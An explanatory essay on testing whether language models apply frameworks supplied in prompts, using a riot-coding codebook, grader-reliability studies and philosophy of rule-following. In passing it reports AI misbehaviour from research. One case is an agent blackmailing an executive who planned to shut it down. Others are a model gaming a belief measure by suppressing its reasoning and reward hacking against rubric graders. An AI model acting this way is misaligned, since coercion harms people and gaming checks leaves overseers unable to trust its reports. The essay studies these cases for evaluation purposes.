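The researchers also placed simple false statements in the prompt without the special marking. The trained models' readings were 0.31 to 0.34, compared with almost zero when the same statements were inside the marking. So the training may have taught the models not to question anything inside the marking, which isn't quite the same as believing it. Before the penalty for citing the prompt was introduced, a fact's reading also did not predict whether the trained model would stand by that fact when challenged.

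Internal readings can also change for reasons that have little to do with acceptance. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations produced by other models or scripted by researchers, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model's character describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god.

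By the end of that conversation, the reading for chakra questions had reversed, so false answers looked true. Gemma's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Its readings for general science questions stayed much the same, and it still answered 95% of those correctly, down from 99%.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as the model playing a role, and two further experiments suggest that it was not converted. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the reading swung back and forth with each change of speaker. It hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the prompt openly presented as a story. The study tested only a few conversations and couldn't show that these representations cause the answers, so some of what was measured may have no effect on them.

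A user who spends an afternoon discussing a theory with a model, both speaking as believers, creates much the same situation. Even a reading that classifies the theory as true might reflect only the role the model is playing.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger warn that their last stage of training makes their results harder to trust. That stage rewarded the model for acting on a fact without naming the source, and they measured belief mainly by that same behavior. A model could therefore improve its score by learning not to mention the prompt.

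The problem appeared in one discarded run, where the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0. The model could no longer mention the source in its reasoning because it wrote so little.

The researchers tried to limit this problem by testing on other kinds of question and adding the internal readings. But a user can create a small version of it by telling a model to stop writing "according to your framework". The phrase will disappear but nothing else will change, and the user will have lost a useful sign of how the model is treating the framework.

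### Does an instruction last?

If a model accepted a framework, one might expect it to keep applying the framework when other parts of the conversation conflict with it. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested this kind of persistence with simple instructions. A user asks the model to answer every question in a certain way, such as by replying "USA". In the next 1 to 50 turns, which the researchers wrote in advance, the assistant replies "EU" instead. The model then answers a new question itself.

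They ran the test on 13 models, with two main types of instruction. One type requires a fixed phrase, and the other a fuller task, such as translating the question into Russian or answering in a casual style. These are some of the average rates at which models kept to the instruction:

| Model | Fixed phrase | Fuller task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
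| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

All the models could carry out these instructions, so most of the failures come from the earlier turns. The attention heads that copy repeated text are a likely cause, because they easily continue a fixed phrase.

To find out what protects the fuller tasks, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two extra instructions. One was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces a one-word answer. The other was to write a few sentences on a fixed topic regardless of the question. The classification was about as fragile as the fixed phrases, while the free text held up at least as well as the fuller tasks. Varied output, rather than engagement with the question, apparently protected the fuller tasks.

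This is a problem for codebooks, because sorting reports into categories produces this fragile kind of output. If a model mislabels a few early reports and nobody corrects them, it may continue the same pattern of mistakes in later ones. Asking for a sentence of explanation with each label might help, although the experiment didn't test that combination.

Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering helped. Moderate reasoning raised its rate for fixed phrases to 64%, from either 10% or 17% (the paper's tables differ), and its rate on the fuller tasks from 57% to 92%. But Hermes-4 70B sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

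Persistence is a poor sign of acceptance. Some models did keep following an instruction for longer when they had independent reasons to agree with it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to state something true or in line with its values 87% of the time, and instructions to state the opposite only 6% of the time. But Llama 3.3 70B followed both kinds of instruction almost every time, so its persistence doesn't show that it agrees with what it was told to say. It kept answering "The earth is flat" on request, even though it had apparently answered in earlier turns that the earth is round.

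When a model stops following an instruction, the reason is also ambiguous. If a user hasn't complained after the assistant has answered "EU" fifty times, they may no longer care about "USA". The experiment can't distinguish a model that has lost track of the instruction from one that has concluded the user no longer cares about it.

### Principles that a model learns in training

Developers sometimes want a model to adopt a framework as its own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the character and values it wants them to have. The company wants the models to apply the constitution's broad principles to new situations instead of following rules mechanically. This is extension too, but the models learn the framework in training and don't need it in their prompts.

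For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution. They note that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it, so they also tested the models in situations that the documents didn't cover. The best-known test checks whether an AI agent resorts to blackmail when it reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

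Training on constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on this test and on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content.

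Recall is stronger evidence here than it is for a framework in a prompt, because the model must answer without the text in its context. But the correlation between recall and behaviour is across models with different amounts and mixtures of training. More training on the constitution could improve both without either indicating the other in any particular model.

The researchers also compared ways of teaching good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 started with a misalignment rate of 22%, averaged over three tests that tempt it to do something harmful:

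- Examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced it to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement.

The last result is the best evidence of the three, because giving advice is very different from being the agent who is tempted. Training close to the test was less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the tests and almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96%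 of cases. Anthropic adds that its checks still can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

Even after this training, something like the "provided facts" problem remained. The models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. A model can evidently describe correctly what Claude is supposed to value without fully applying the description to itself.

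Asking the model whether it agrees with the constitution doesn't settle whether it accepts it. *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing, reports that every time Claude Mythos Preview endorsed the document, it also pointed out that its training had presumably shaped it to agree, so it was unclear how much its endorsement meant.

### When acceptance would be a fault

For many purposes, a model only needs to apply a framework correctly. A political scientist who wants 20,000 reports coded by the BFRS rules doesn't need the model to believe in those rules, and such a belief would get in the way if the next project used ACLED's. A historian who asks how a follower of phlogiston theory would explain rusting wants an answer that is correct within the theory, but wouldn't want the model to use phlogiston in a later answer about fire safety.

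Models can change their views too readily. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues before and after the models discussed or read about them. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the moral and safety questions. When the other model used a deliberate persuasion technique, the figure was as high as 72.7%. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions just from reading long texts on the subject.

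Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool or action implied a position. These choices changed too, but not always to the same extent as the models' stated positions. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position 24.9% of the time and its choices 40.0% of the time. If a user asks a model whether it now accepts a theory, the answer may therefore overstate or understate how far it does.

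In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models became more willing to accept false claims about wind energy after reading material on unrelated subjects. The increase was between about 4 and 27 percentage points, depending on the claim. If a model agrees with a theory more after a long chat, the increase may therefore have nothing to do with the theory, even if the model isn't mirroring the user.

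The opposite mistake is to let disbelief interfere with the task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) follows up a finding about users who state a belief and then ask the model whether they hold it. The correct answer is "yes" whether or not the belief is true, but models answer "no" more often when it is false. Checking facts is usually a good habit, but here the user didn't ask whether the belief is true. Someone who asks what an unorthodox theory predicts could likewise get a correction instead of a prediction.

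People developing a theory need a model that can work out what the theory implies, and an honest opinion of whether it is any good. A model that had accepted the theory might work out its implications well, but it would be a poor choice for judging it. Long conversations can shift a model's views, so it makes sense to ask for the opinion in a new conversation, without indicating whose theory it is.

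## How should a test for a particular framework be built?

A good test uses new cases where the framework leads to a different answer from the model's default, and runs them with the framework present, absent and altered. For the riot rule, that takes about 40 suitable reports and an answer key that the tester writes beforehand. Deciding on the right answers is often the hardest part.

### Write the operation as steps

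A tester first needs to turn the BFRS entry for riots into a procedure that ends in one answer. For a violent clash between two sides, the steps might be:

1. Were the groups sizeable, or was one of them an informally assembled crowd? If neither, the event isn't a riot.
2. Was one side a state force? If not, the event is a riot.
3. If so, did the police and the crowd clash at least twice around a single event? If they did, it is a riot. Otherwise it is a violent political demonstration.

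Writing the steps down exposes gaps, such as whether "police" in the exception includes the Rangers, or how many people make a sizeable group. The tester has to settle these questions or avoid cases that depend on them. If the steps lead two careful people to different labels, a model's disagreement with the answer key shows very little about whether it absorbed the framework.

Even the codebook's own examples can be contestable. It counts the mob that attacked police over a gambling raid as a "violent political demonstration", but its definition of that category requires crowds to gather "in response to a political event", which hardly describes the raid. The same entry classifies an attack on two brothers over land as a riot because the motive wasn't political, and by that reasoning the gambling mob's attack was a riot too.

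A tester could treat the codebook's examples as binding, accept either label, or leave such cases out. Leaving them out is safest for the main score. Existing labels also need checking. When Halterman and Keith reviewed samples of Mistral-7B's answers by hand, they judged the human label wrong for about 4% of the BFRS reports, 8% of the manifesto sentences and 10% of the US protest reports.

### Find cases that discriminate

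The reports should be new to the model. Halterman and Keith thought that models were unlikely to have trained on the labelled BFRS texts, but the data are public and newer models may have trained on them. Recent news is the simplest source. A tester can also invent reports or alter real ones, as Dou and colleagues did with their material. Changing one fact is especially useful because it can change the right label while leaving the rest of the report almost the same, as when a rival student group replaces the Rangers.

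The tester then asks the model several times, without giving it the codebook, whether each event was a riot. The tester keeps the reports for which the model's usual answer differs from the key.

Some of these discriminating cases should have "riot" as the default answer but not the codebook's, and others should have the reverse. When a mob fights the police once, the default answer is probably "riot", but the codebook's answer is "violent political demonstration". When a political march fights the police twice, the default answer is probably "demonstration", but the codebook's exception makes it a riot. If every case were of the first kind, a model could get full marks by avoiding the word "riot" whenever the codebook was in its prompt.

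Good cases of the first kind are hard to find. A more political crowd makes the model more likely to call the event a demonstration anyway, while a less political one makes the case more like the gambling raid. The best reports are in between, such as one about a crowd that is angry about a fuel tax, loots some shops and stones the police.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some cases will pass the initial screening by chance. The tester should therefore run the no-framework condition again during the test and use the second result as the baseline. Including a few ordinary cases, where the default answer is correct, will catch a model that simply avoids the default answer in every case.

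### Vary the distance

The cases should also differ in how closely they resemble the examples in the codebook. These reports are invented:

| Type of case | Report | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of event | In Quetta, a crowd protesting against a fuel tax loots two shops and stones the police | Violent political demonstration |
| Different setting | A letter from 1840 describes dockworkers who gathered to oppose a new wage law and fought a party of marines | Violent political demonstration |
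| Exception clause | Students marching against an arrest fight the police at the campus gate at noon and outside the police station at dusk | Riot |
| Outside the rule | A crush at a railway station injures forty people after a train changes platform | None of these |

The last type needs a change to the prompt. Halterman and Keith instruct the model to return the best-fitting label and nothing else, so it has no way to answer that no category fits. The tester should add "none of these" to the options wherever the prompt lists categories.

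Each type of case should have its own score. A model that got all 14 ordinary cases right and all 6 exceptions wrong would score 70% overall, which looks like moderate success even though the model never applied the exception.

### Run five conditions

Each report should go into a new conversation, because a run of earlier labels can influence the next one.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it helps to measure |
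|---|---|---|
| No framework | The report and a plain question about whether it describes a riot | The default answer |
| Full framework | The report and the whole codebook | Performance in normal use |
| Labels without definitions | The report and the names of the categories | How much the names contribute |
| Neutral labels | The codebook with placeholders for the names | How well the definitions work without familiar names |
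| Changed rule | The codebook, edited so that a riot requires a state force | Whether the answers change with the definition |

The test needs a condition that gives the model only the list of labels, because a model that sees "violent political demonstration" among the options may choose it without using its definition. Mishra and colleagues found that names alone can account for much of a model's score. On BFRS, Mistral-7B scored 0.449 with only the names and 0.548 with the codebook, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.591 and 0.704. On the US protest reports, both models did slightly worse with the codebook than with the names alone.

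For the neutral-label condition, the tester has to remove the names from the text of the entries as well as from their headings.

The changed rule tests whether a model adopts a new category boundary. Mishra and colleagues point out that their label swaps don't test this, only whether a model adopts a new pairing of labels and definitions. Real codebook revisions often move a category's boundary but keep its name. Here the new rule might read: "At least one side must be a state force. Clashes between civilians belong under 'none of these'."

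This condition needs its own discriminating cases, as the following comparison shows:

| Event | Probable default | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd fights the police once | Riot | Not a riot | Riot |
| Two groups of civilians fight | Riot | Riot | Not a riot |

A model that ignored the codebook would still get the first event right under the changed rule, so only the second event tests whether the model follows the new rule. The tester therefore needs about 20 more reports, all about clashes between civilians, such as villagers fighting over an irrigation canal or supporters of two cricket teams fighting after a match. Running these reports with the original codebook as well will show whether the answer changes from "riot" when the rule does.

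The edit has to cover the whole codebook. The riot entry's positive example is a clash between two student organisations, and the entry for violent political demonstrations classifies a clash between two non-state groups as a riot. If either passage remains, a model can give the old answer by following the prompt, as could happen in He and colleagues' swap test. The edit must also remove the exclusion of state forces and the exception for repeated clashes.

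### Fix the key and grade blind

The tester should write the answer key before running the model, because a plausible answer is easy to justify once the tester has seen it. Ideally, two people label the reports independently and drop any they can't agree on.

If the model returns only a label, a program can compare it with the key. If the model writes a paragraph, a grader who sees neither the key nor the condition can identify the label it gives as its final answer, and a program can then compare that label with the key. Placeholders such as "LABEL_7" would reveal the condition, so the tester should replace them with the original labels before the grader reads the paragraph.

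Hiding the condition from graders matters whether they are models or people. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that the label in a file's name can change the score a model gives to identical text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models stopped favouring their own work when they graded blind. Labelling work as the grader's own or someone else's was enough to raise or lower its score, even when the label was false. A filename such as "full_codebook_run.txt" could similarly bias a grader by revealing the condition.

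### How reliable are model graders?

Judging an explanation is harder than identifying a label, and graders agree much more when they have an answer key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. On 12 of the questions, Lin varied whether the graders had the official answer and detailed criteria, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. Agreement was 0.880 with both, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks.

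Lin had no human graders for comparison, and graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. So Lin included blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and sheets containing the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. A tester can easily copy this check.

Other studies have compared model graders with people or with stronger models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and warn against relying on raw agreement. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

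κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that 18 of 20 answers about riots are right and the grader approves all 20. Its raw agreement is 90%, but its kappa is 0, because it hasn't distinguished right from wrong at all. On one benchmark, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. (Part of that gap is probably due to ties, which the 85% leaves out and the kappa apparently includes.)

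*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' judgments of whether answers met specific criteria with those of a panel of three frontier models. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 4% of the criteria and wrongly failed about 3%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10% in medicine and 20% in science. When models trained against a grader got credit they didn't deserve, the most common reason was that a criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. A grader with this weakness might accept an explanation of the riot rule that leaves out the exception.

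Graders can also miss a small change that reverses the right verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that affected only the wording, but changed it after just 31.9% of edits that should have changed it, such as widening a claim about one river basin to all basins. Under the riot rule, adding "again" to "the police clashed with the crowd" could also reverse the right verdict.

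A tester who uses a model grader should compare its scores with human scores on a sample. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) recommends 30 to 100 human-scored essays for calibrating an essay grader. It also reports that upgrading a grader shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so one version should grade the whole test. Averaging repeated gradings makes the scores more stable but doesn't correct a bias.

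### Do graders reward the framework's vocabulary?

No study seems to have directly tested whether graders give extra credit for using the terms of a framework supplied in a prompt. Related studies suggest this is a real risk, though its size probably depends on the grader and on whether the grader has an answer key.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas, making some hollow or flawed but more persuasive. Model judges gave the sounder, plainly written idea a higher score in only about 55% of pairs. Ties counted against the judge, so this is slightly better than guessing. Adding a tool that warned the judge about style raised the figure to about 90%.

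Model graders may also check whether an answer covers a topic without checking whether it is right. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed feedback on 3,041 students' answers to computer science questions. On the weakest answers, teachers pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments, while three inexpensive models did so in 5% to 7% of theirs. The models mostly listed what was missing. The true gap may be smaller, because the models' comments were less than half as long as the teachers' and the study identified mentions of misconceptions by searching for typical words. Still, an answer that mentions state forces, repeated clashes and political events could get a high score from such a grader even if it connects them wrongly.

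Technical wording doesn't always help. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that adding formulaic phrases raised one automated system's scores only very slightly. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting sources, a different task from grading. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence, but a plausible description of methods made a source much more influential, even when its statistics were impossible. A framework's own terms always sound appropriate in an answer about that framework, so they may act more like the plausible description than the misplaced jargon.

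Graders can also mark down good answers written in plain words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that failed a correct contract analysis because the analysis explained the problem from a different angle than the reference answer. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three frontier models grade explanations of investment decisions, and correct but very short explanations scored 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones on a five-point scale. Lin found no preference for longer answers when graders had a rubric, which is another reason to give them the key.

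The best precaution is to plant a few control answers among the real ones. For the riot rule, one might defend the wrong label using all the codebook's terms, and another might give the right label and reason in everyday language:

> Not a riot. They were there about the tax, they fought the police, and it only happened once.

A grader that passes the first or fails the second shouldn't grade the test.

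### Report the uncertainty

Suppose the model gets 17 of 20 discriminating cases right with the full codebook. That is 85%, but 20 cases can't pin down its long-run success rate very well. A common way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.85, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the model could be getting anywhere from one case in three to one in twenty wrong. With 85 right out of 100, the interval narrows to between 77% and 91%.

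Running the same 20 reports five times still gives only 20 distinct cases. The repeats show how consistent the model is on those reports, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle others.

Comparing conditions takes fewer cases because each report acts as its own control. Suppose the model gets 17 of 20 reports right with the codebook and 5 right with only the labels. If 13 reports went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. So 20 cases can be enough to show that the definitions made a difference, though they give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. Mishra and colleagues apply the same principle by resampling the same documents for both conditions.

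### Read the pattern

The pattern across all five conditions can be much stronger evidence than the result of any one. The scores below are invented. The first four columns count the answers that match the original codebook on 20 discriminating cases, and the fifth counts the answers that match the changed rule on 20 clashes between civilians.

| No framework | Labels only | Full codebook | Neutral labels | Changed rule | Likely reading |
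|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 17 | The answers follow the supplied definitions |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | The model is giving its default answers |
| 2 | 14 | 15 | 5 | 3 | The category names are doing most of the work |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 4 | The model follows the original rule but not the new one |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 | The model applies only part of the rule, or applies it unreliably |
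| 11 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 16 | Many of the original cases don't discriminate |

The fourth pattern may occur because the tester left a piece of the old rule in the prompt, because the model learned the BFRS codebook in training, or because it treated the new rule as a mistake. The first cause is the easiest to check. For the fifth pattern, comparing the scores for each type of case should show whether the errors are concentrated in the exceptions or the unfamiliar settings.

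Real results will be less tidy, so it helps to decide in advance what will count as success. Before collecting any data, Chang and colleagues decided to conclude that their graders penalised brevity if short explanations scored more than 0.5 points below ordinary ones, and that they didn't if the scores were within 0.3 points. Someone testing the riot rule could require the model to get at least 15 of 20 right under both the original and the changed rule.

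### Frameworks without an answer key

Some frameworks allow more than one right answer. For example, a critic might believe that every good lyric poem addresses two listeners. The critic's method is to find the line where the speaker turns from one listener to the other, then explain what the speaker couldn't say to the first. Two skilled readers might choose different lines in the same poem, but the critic can probably tell a reading that uses the method from one that only talks about listeners.

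The critic can then compare readings blind. For each of 20 new poems, the model writes one reading with the full method in its prompt and another with only a list of the critic's terms. The critic sees the two readings in random order and picks the one that better carries out the method. Both prompts need to contain the terms, or the critic could recognize the full-method reading by its vocabulary. Random guessing would pick the full-method reading at least 15 times out of 20 only about 2% of the time.

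The critic can also misjudge the readings. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) warns that polished wording can influence how people judge an interpretation, even a shallow one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness. The readings should therefore be similar in length and style. The critic should also judge a few pairs again some weeks later, with the order reversed. If the choices often change, the comparison is weak evidence about the model.

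Replacing the critic with a model would be risky. According to *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), model graders can come close to human judgments when the criteria are well defined, but researchers know much less about their reliability in other cases. Some graders also favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time.

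Another way to test the model is to ask it for predictions. Suppose a novelist has a theory of character in which people will give up a friendship before they give up the fault they are proudest of. The novelist gives the model the first half of an unpublished story and asks what the main character will do next. Before seeing the answer, the novelist writes down what the theory predicts. The model needs to make a different prediction about the same story when it isn't given the theory.

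The test should compare the model's prediction with the novelist's, not with the ending of the story. Comparing it with the ending would test the theory itself, because a model that perfectly applies a wrong theory will predict the wrong ending.

It also helps if a second person who knows the theory writes predictions independently. If the two can't agree on what a theory of character predicts, there is no settled answer for the model to match. Chang and colleagues faced a similar problem, since nobody yet knew how the investments would turn out. They decided in advance to publish a main result only if their graders' agreement reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, and to stop if it fell below 0.2. Agreement was 0.72 overall but only 0.20 on whether an explanation took account of the investor's constraints, so they made no claim about that quality.

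Finally, the test should include cases where the framework doesn't apply. The critic might choose 15 poems that suit the method and 5 that don't, such as a poem with only one listener or a recipe in verse. The prompt should allow the answer "this method doesn't apply", because models tend to accept the framing of a request. If the model gives that answer for exactly four poems, all among the critic's five, the result is unlikely to be luck, since four poems picked at random would all be among those five only about 0.1% of the time. If the model finds a second listener in the recipe, it is probably imitating the critic's style without checking whether the method applies.

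## What can success or failure on new cases not settle?

Even a well-built test can't settle exactly which rule a model is following, or whether the rule came from the prompt or from training. Failures are ambiguous too, because a model can absorb a framework and still get a hard case wrong. Philosophers also disagree about whether correct answers are enough for understanding.

### More than one rule fits

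In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to continue number series on command. Given "+2", the pupil writes the even numbers correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil can't see the mistake and says "But I went on in the same way!" Perhaps the pupil took "+2" to mean adding 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit that rule as well as they fit the teacher's. Philosophers still dispute the moral of the story, as Ginsborg explains in *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020).

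Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

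*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your earlier sums fit quus, so if you want to go on using the word as before, you should answer 5. Pointing to a general instruction you learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

The quus problem also applies to the riot rule. Forty correct labels fit the BFRS rule, but they also fit a rule that gives the same labels, except that it labels any report mentioning more than six groups "assassination". If no test report mentions that many groups, the two rules predict the same answers. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1 whatever the model scores, so any reason to prefer the BFRS rule has to come from outside the test.

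One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quaddition. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding is also a more natural thing to mean, since quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Critics object that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. That may be a good objection for people, but a tester is comparing hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and can reasonably start with the simpler one.

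Another reply is that people mean addition if they are disposed to give the sum, even for questions nobody has asked them. This runs into trouble with numbers too large for any human brain to add, and with mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if their dispositions settle what they mean, 28 is the right answer to their question. Kripke also objects that a disposition determines what people *will* say, whereas meaning concerns what they *should* say. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, finds this convincing for the meanings of words, which have to guide a speaker, but not for the contents of mental states. This objection matters little here, since a tester mostly wants to know what the model will do. The problem of mistakes is harder to avoid, because a model that mislabels every repeated clash could be following the BFRS rule badly or a different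 rule perfectly.

The answer Kripke gives on Wittgenstein's behalf appeals to the community. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree with ours often enough and their mistakes look like ordinary slips. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from this that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, make the narrower point that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model in a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments.

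A conversation is closer to a shared practice than a benchmark is. The user can correct a label, and the model can defend it or change it. Whether that counts as taking part is debatable, particularly as the correction is gone when the conversation ends. (A user who has just invented a framework has the opposite problem. The model may be the only other party that has ever applied it.)

In practice, the rule about six groups shouldn't be a concern, because nothing in training would lead a model to it. More plausible rules are a bigger problem. A model that never calls an event a riot when the police are involved will agree with the BFRS codebook whenever a report describes only one clash with the police, and will differ from it only on reports of repeated clashes. The best a tester can do is think of other rules a model might plausibly follow and include cases where those rules and the codebook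 give different answers.

It's hard to know which misunderstandings are plausible for a model, since teachers know the usual human ones but nobody has a similar list for models. Barman and colleagues report a failure that looks a little like quus. Models trained on addition did almost perfectly with numbers of the lengths they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Of the six remedies the researchers examined from the literature, many extended the range, but none removed the collapse. Evidently, a model's performance can change at a boundary that nobody mentioned and that no sensible pupil would invent.

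### A machine with stored answers

Suppose now that a machine gives the right answer in every possible case. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even this wouldn't make it intelligent. The background is Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's machine works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite.
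2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types out the second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types out the fourth, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The copier plays brilliantly but may hardly know the game. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

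The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Stuart Shieber, 2014) examines the physical limits in detail. Shieber's short summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports that a memorizing machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

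Block had already replied that the size doesn't matter. If someone *defines* intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, one conceivable counterexample refutes the definition, whether or not physics allows it. That seems right, but correct answers can still be evidence of absorption if they would be unlikely without it, and Shieber's argument supports that condition for long and varied tests.

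Testing a framework on new material largely rules out stored answers, since nobody can have stored the right labels for reports that a tester wrote this morning. But Block also mentions a more modest machine, with a small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". This machine is the one to worry about, because a nearest-neighbour lookup of roughly this kind, with a small store and one trick, recovered most of the benefit of labelled examples on BFRS.

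### Learned from the prompt or remembered?

Suppose a user develops what they believe is a new theory, that people change their opinions to fit what they have already done. The theory is close to cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger described in 1957 and which is covered at length in any large model's training data. The model may recognise the theory and answer from what it learned in training, perhaps including parts the user never wrote down.

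Comparing answers with and without the framework won't show whether the model learned it from the prompt or already knew it from training. Without the user's text, nothing directs the model to favour dissonance over other explanations, so its answers will change when the text is added, but the text may only have indicated which known theory to use. One check is to add a condition with just a one-line hint, such as "explain this in terms of cognitive dissonance". If the hint works as well as the full text, the user's own definitions contributed little. Another check is to test cases where the user's version and Festinger's disagree.

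Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that language models in general extrapolate from training material that the context directs them to. This can go well beyond repetition. After "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model will answer 12, which requires detecting that each sum is one too high. They argue that any test of whether a model applies knowledge to something new must first rule out both memory and this kind of extrapolation.

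GPT-4 found a working plan for 35.6% of the problems in a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. When researchers consistently replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones but kept the structure of the problems, its success rate fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one. This is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on the familiar description. GPT-4 is far behind current models, though, so we can't conclude from this result that they have the same limitation. Renaming is still a useful test for any framework whose terms the model may know.

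The demand to rule out extrapolation altogether seems too strict. Even the invented languages that models followed without examples were described in plain English. A model couldn't read a framework that had nothing in common with its training data. Learning from a prompt is therefore a matter of degree.

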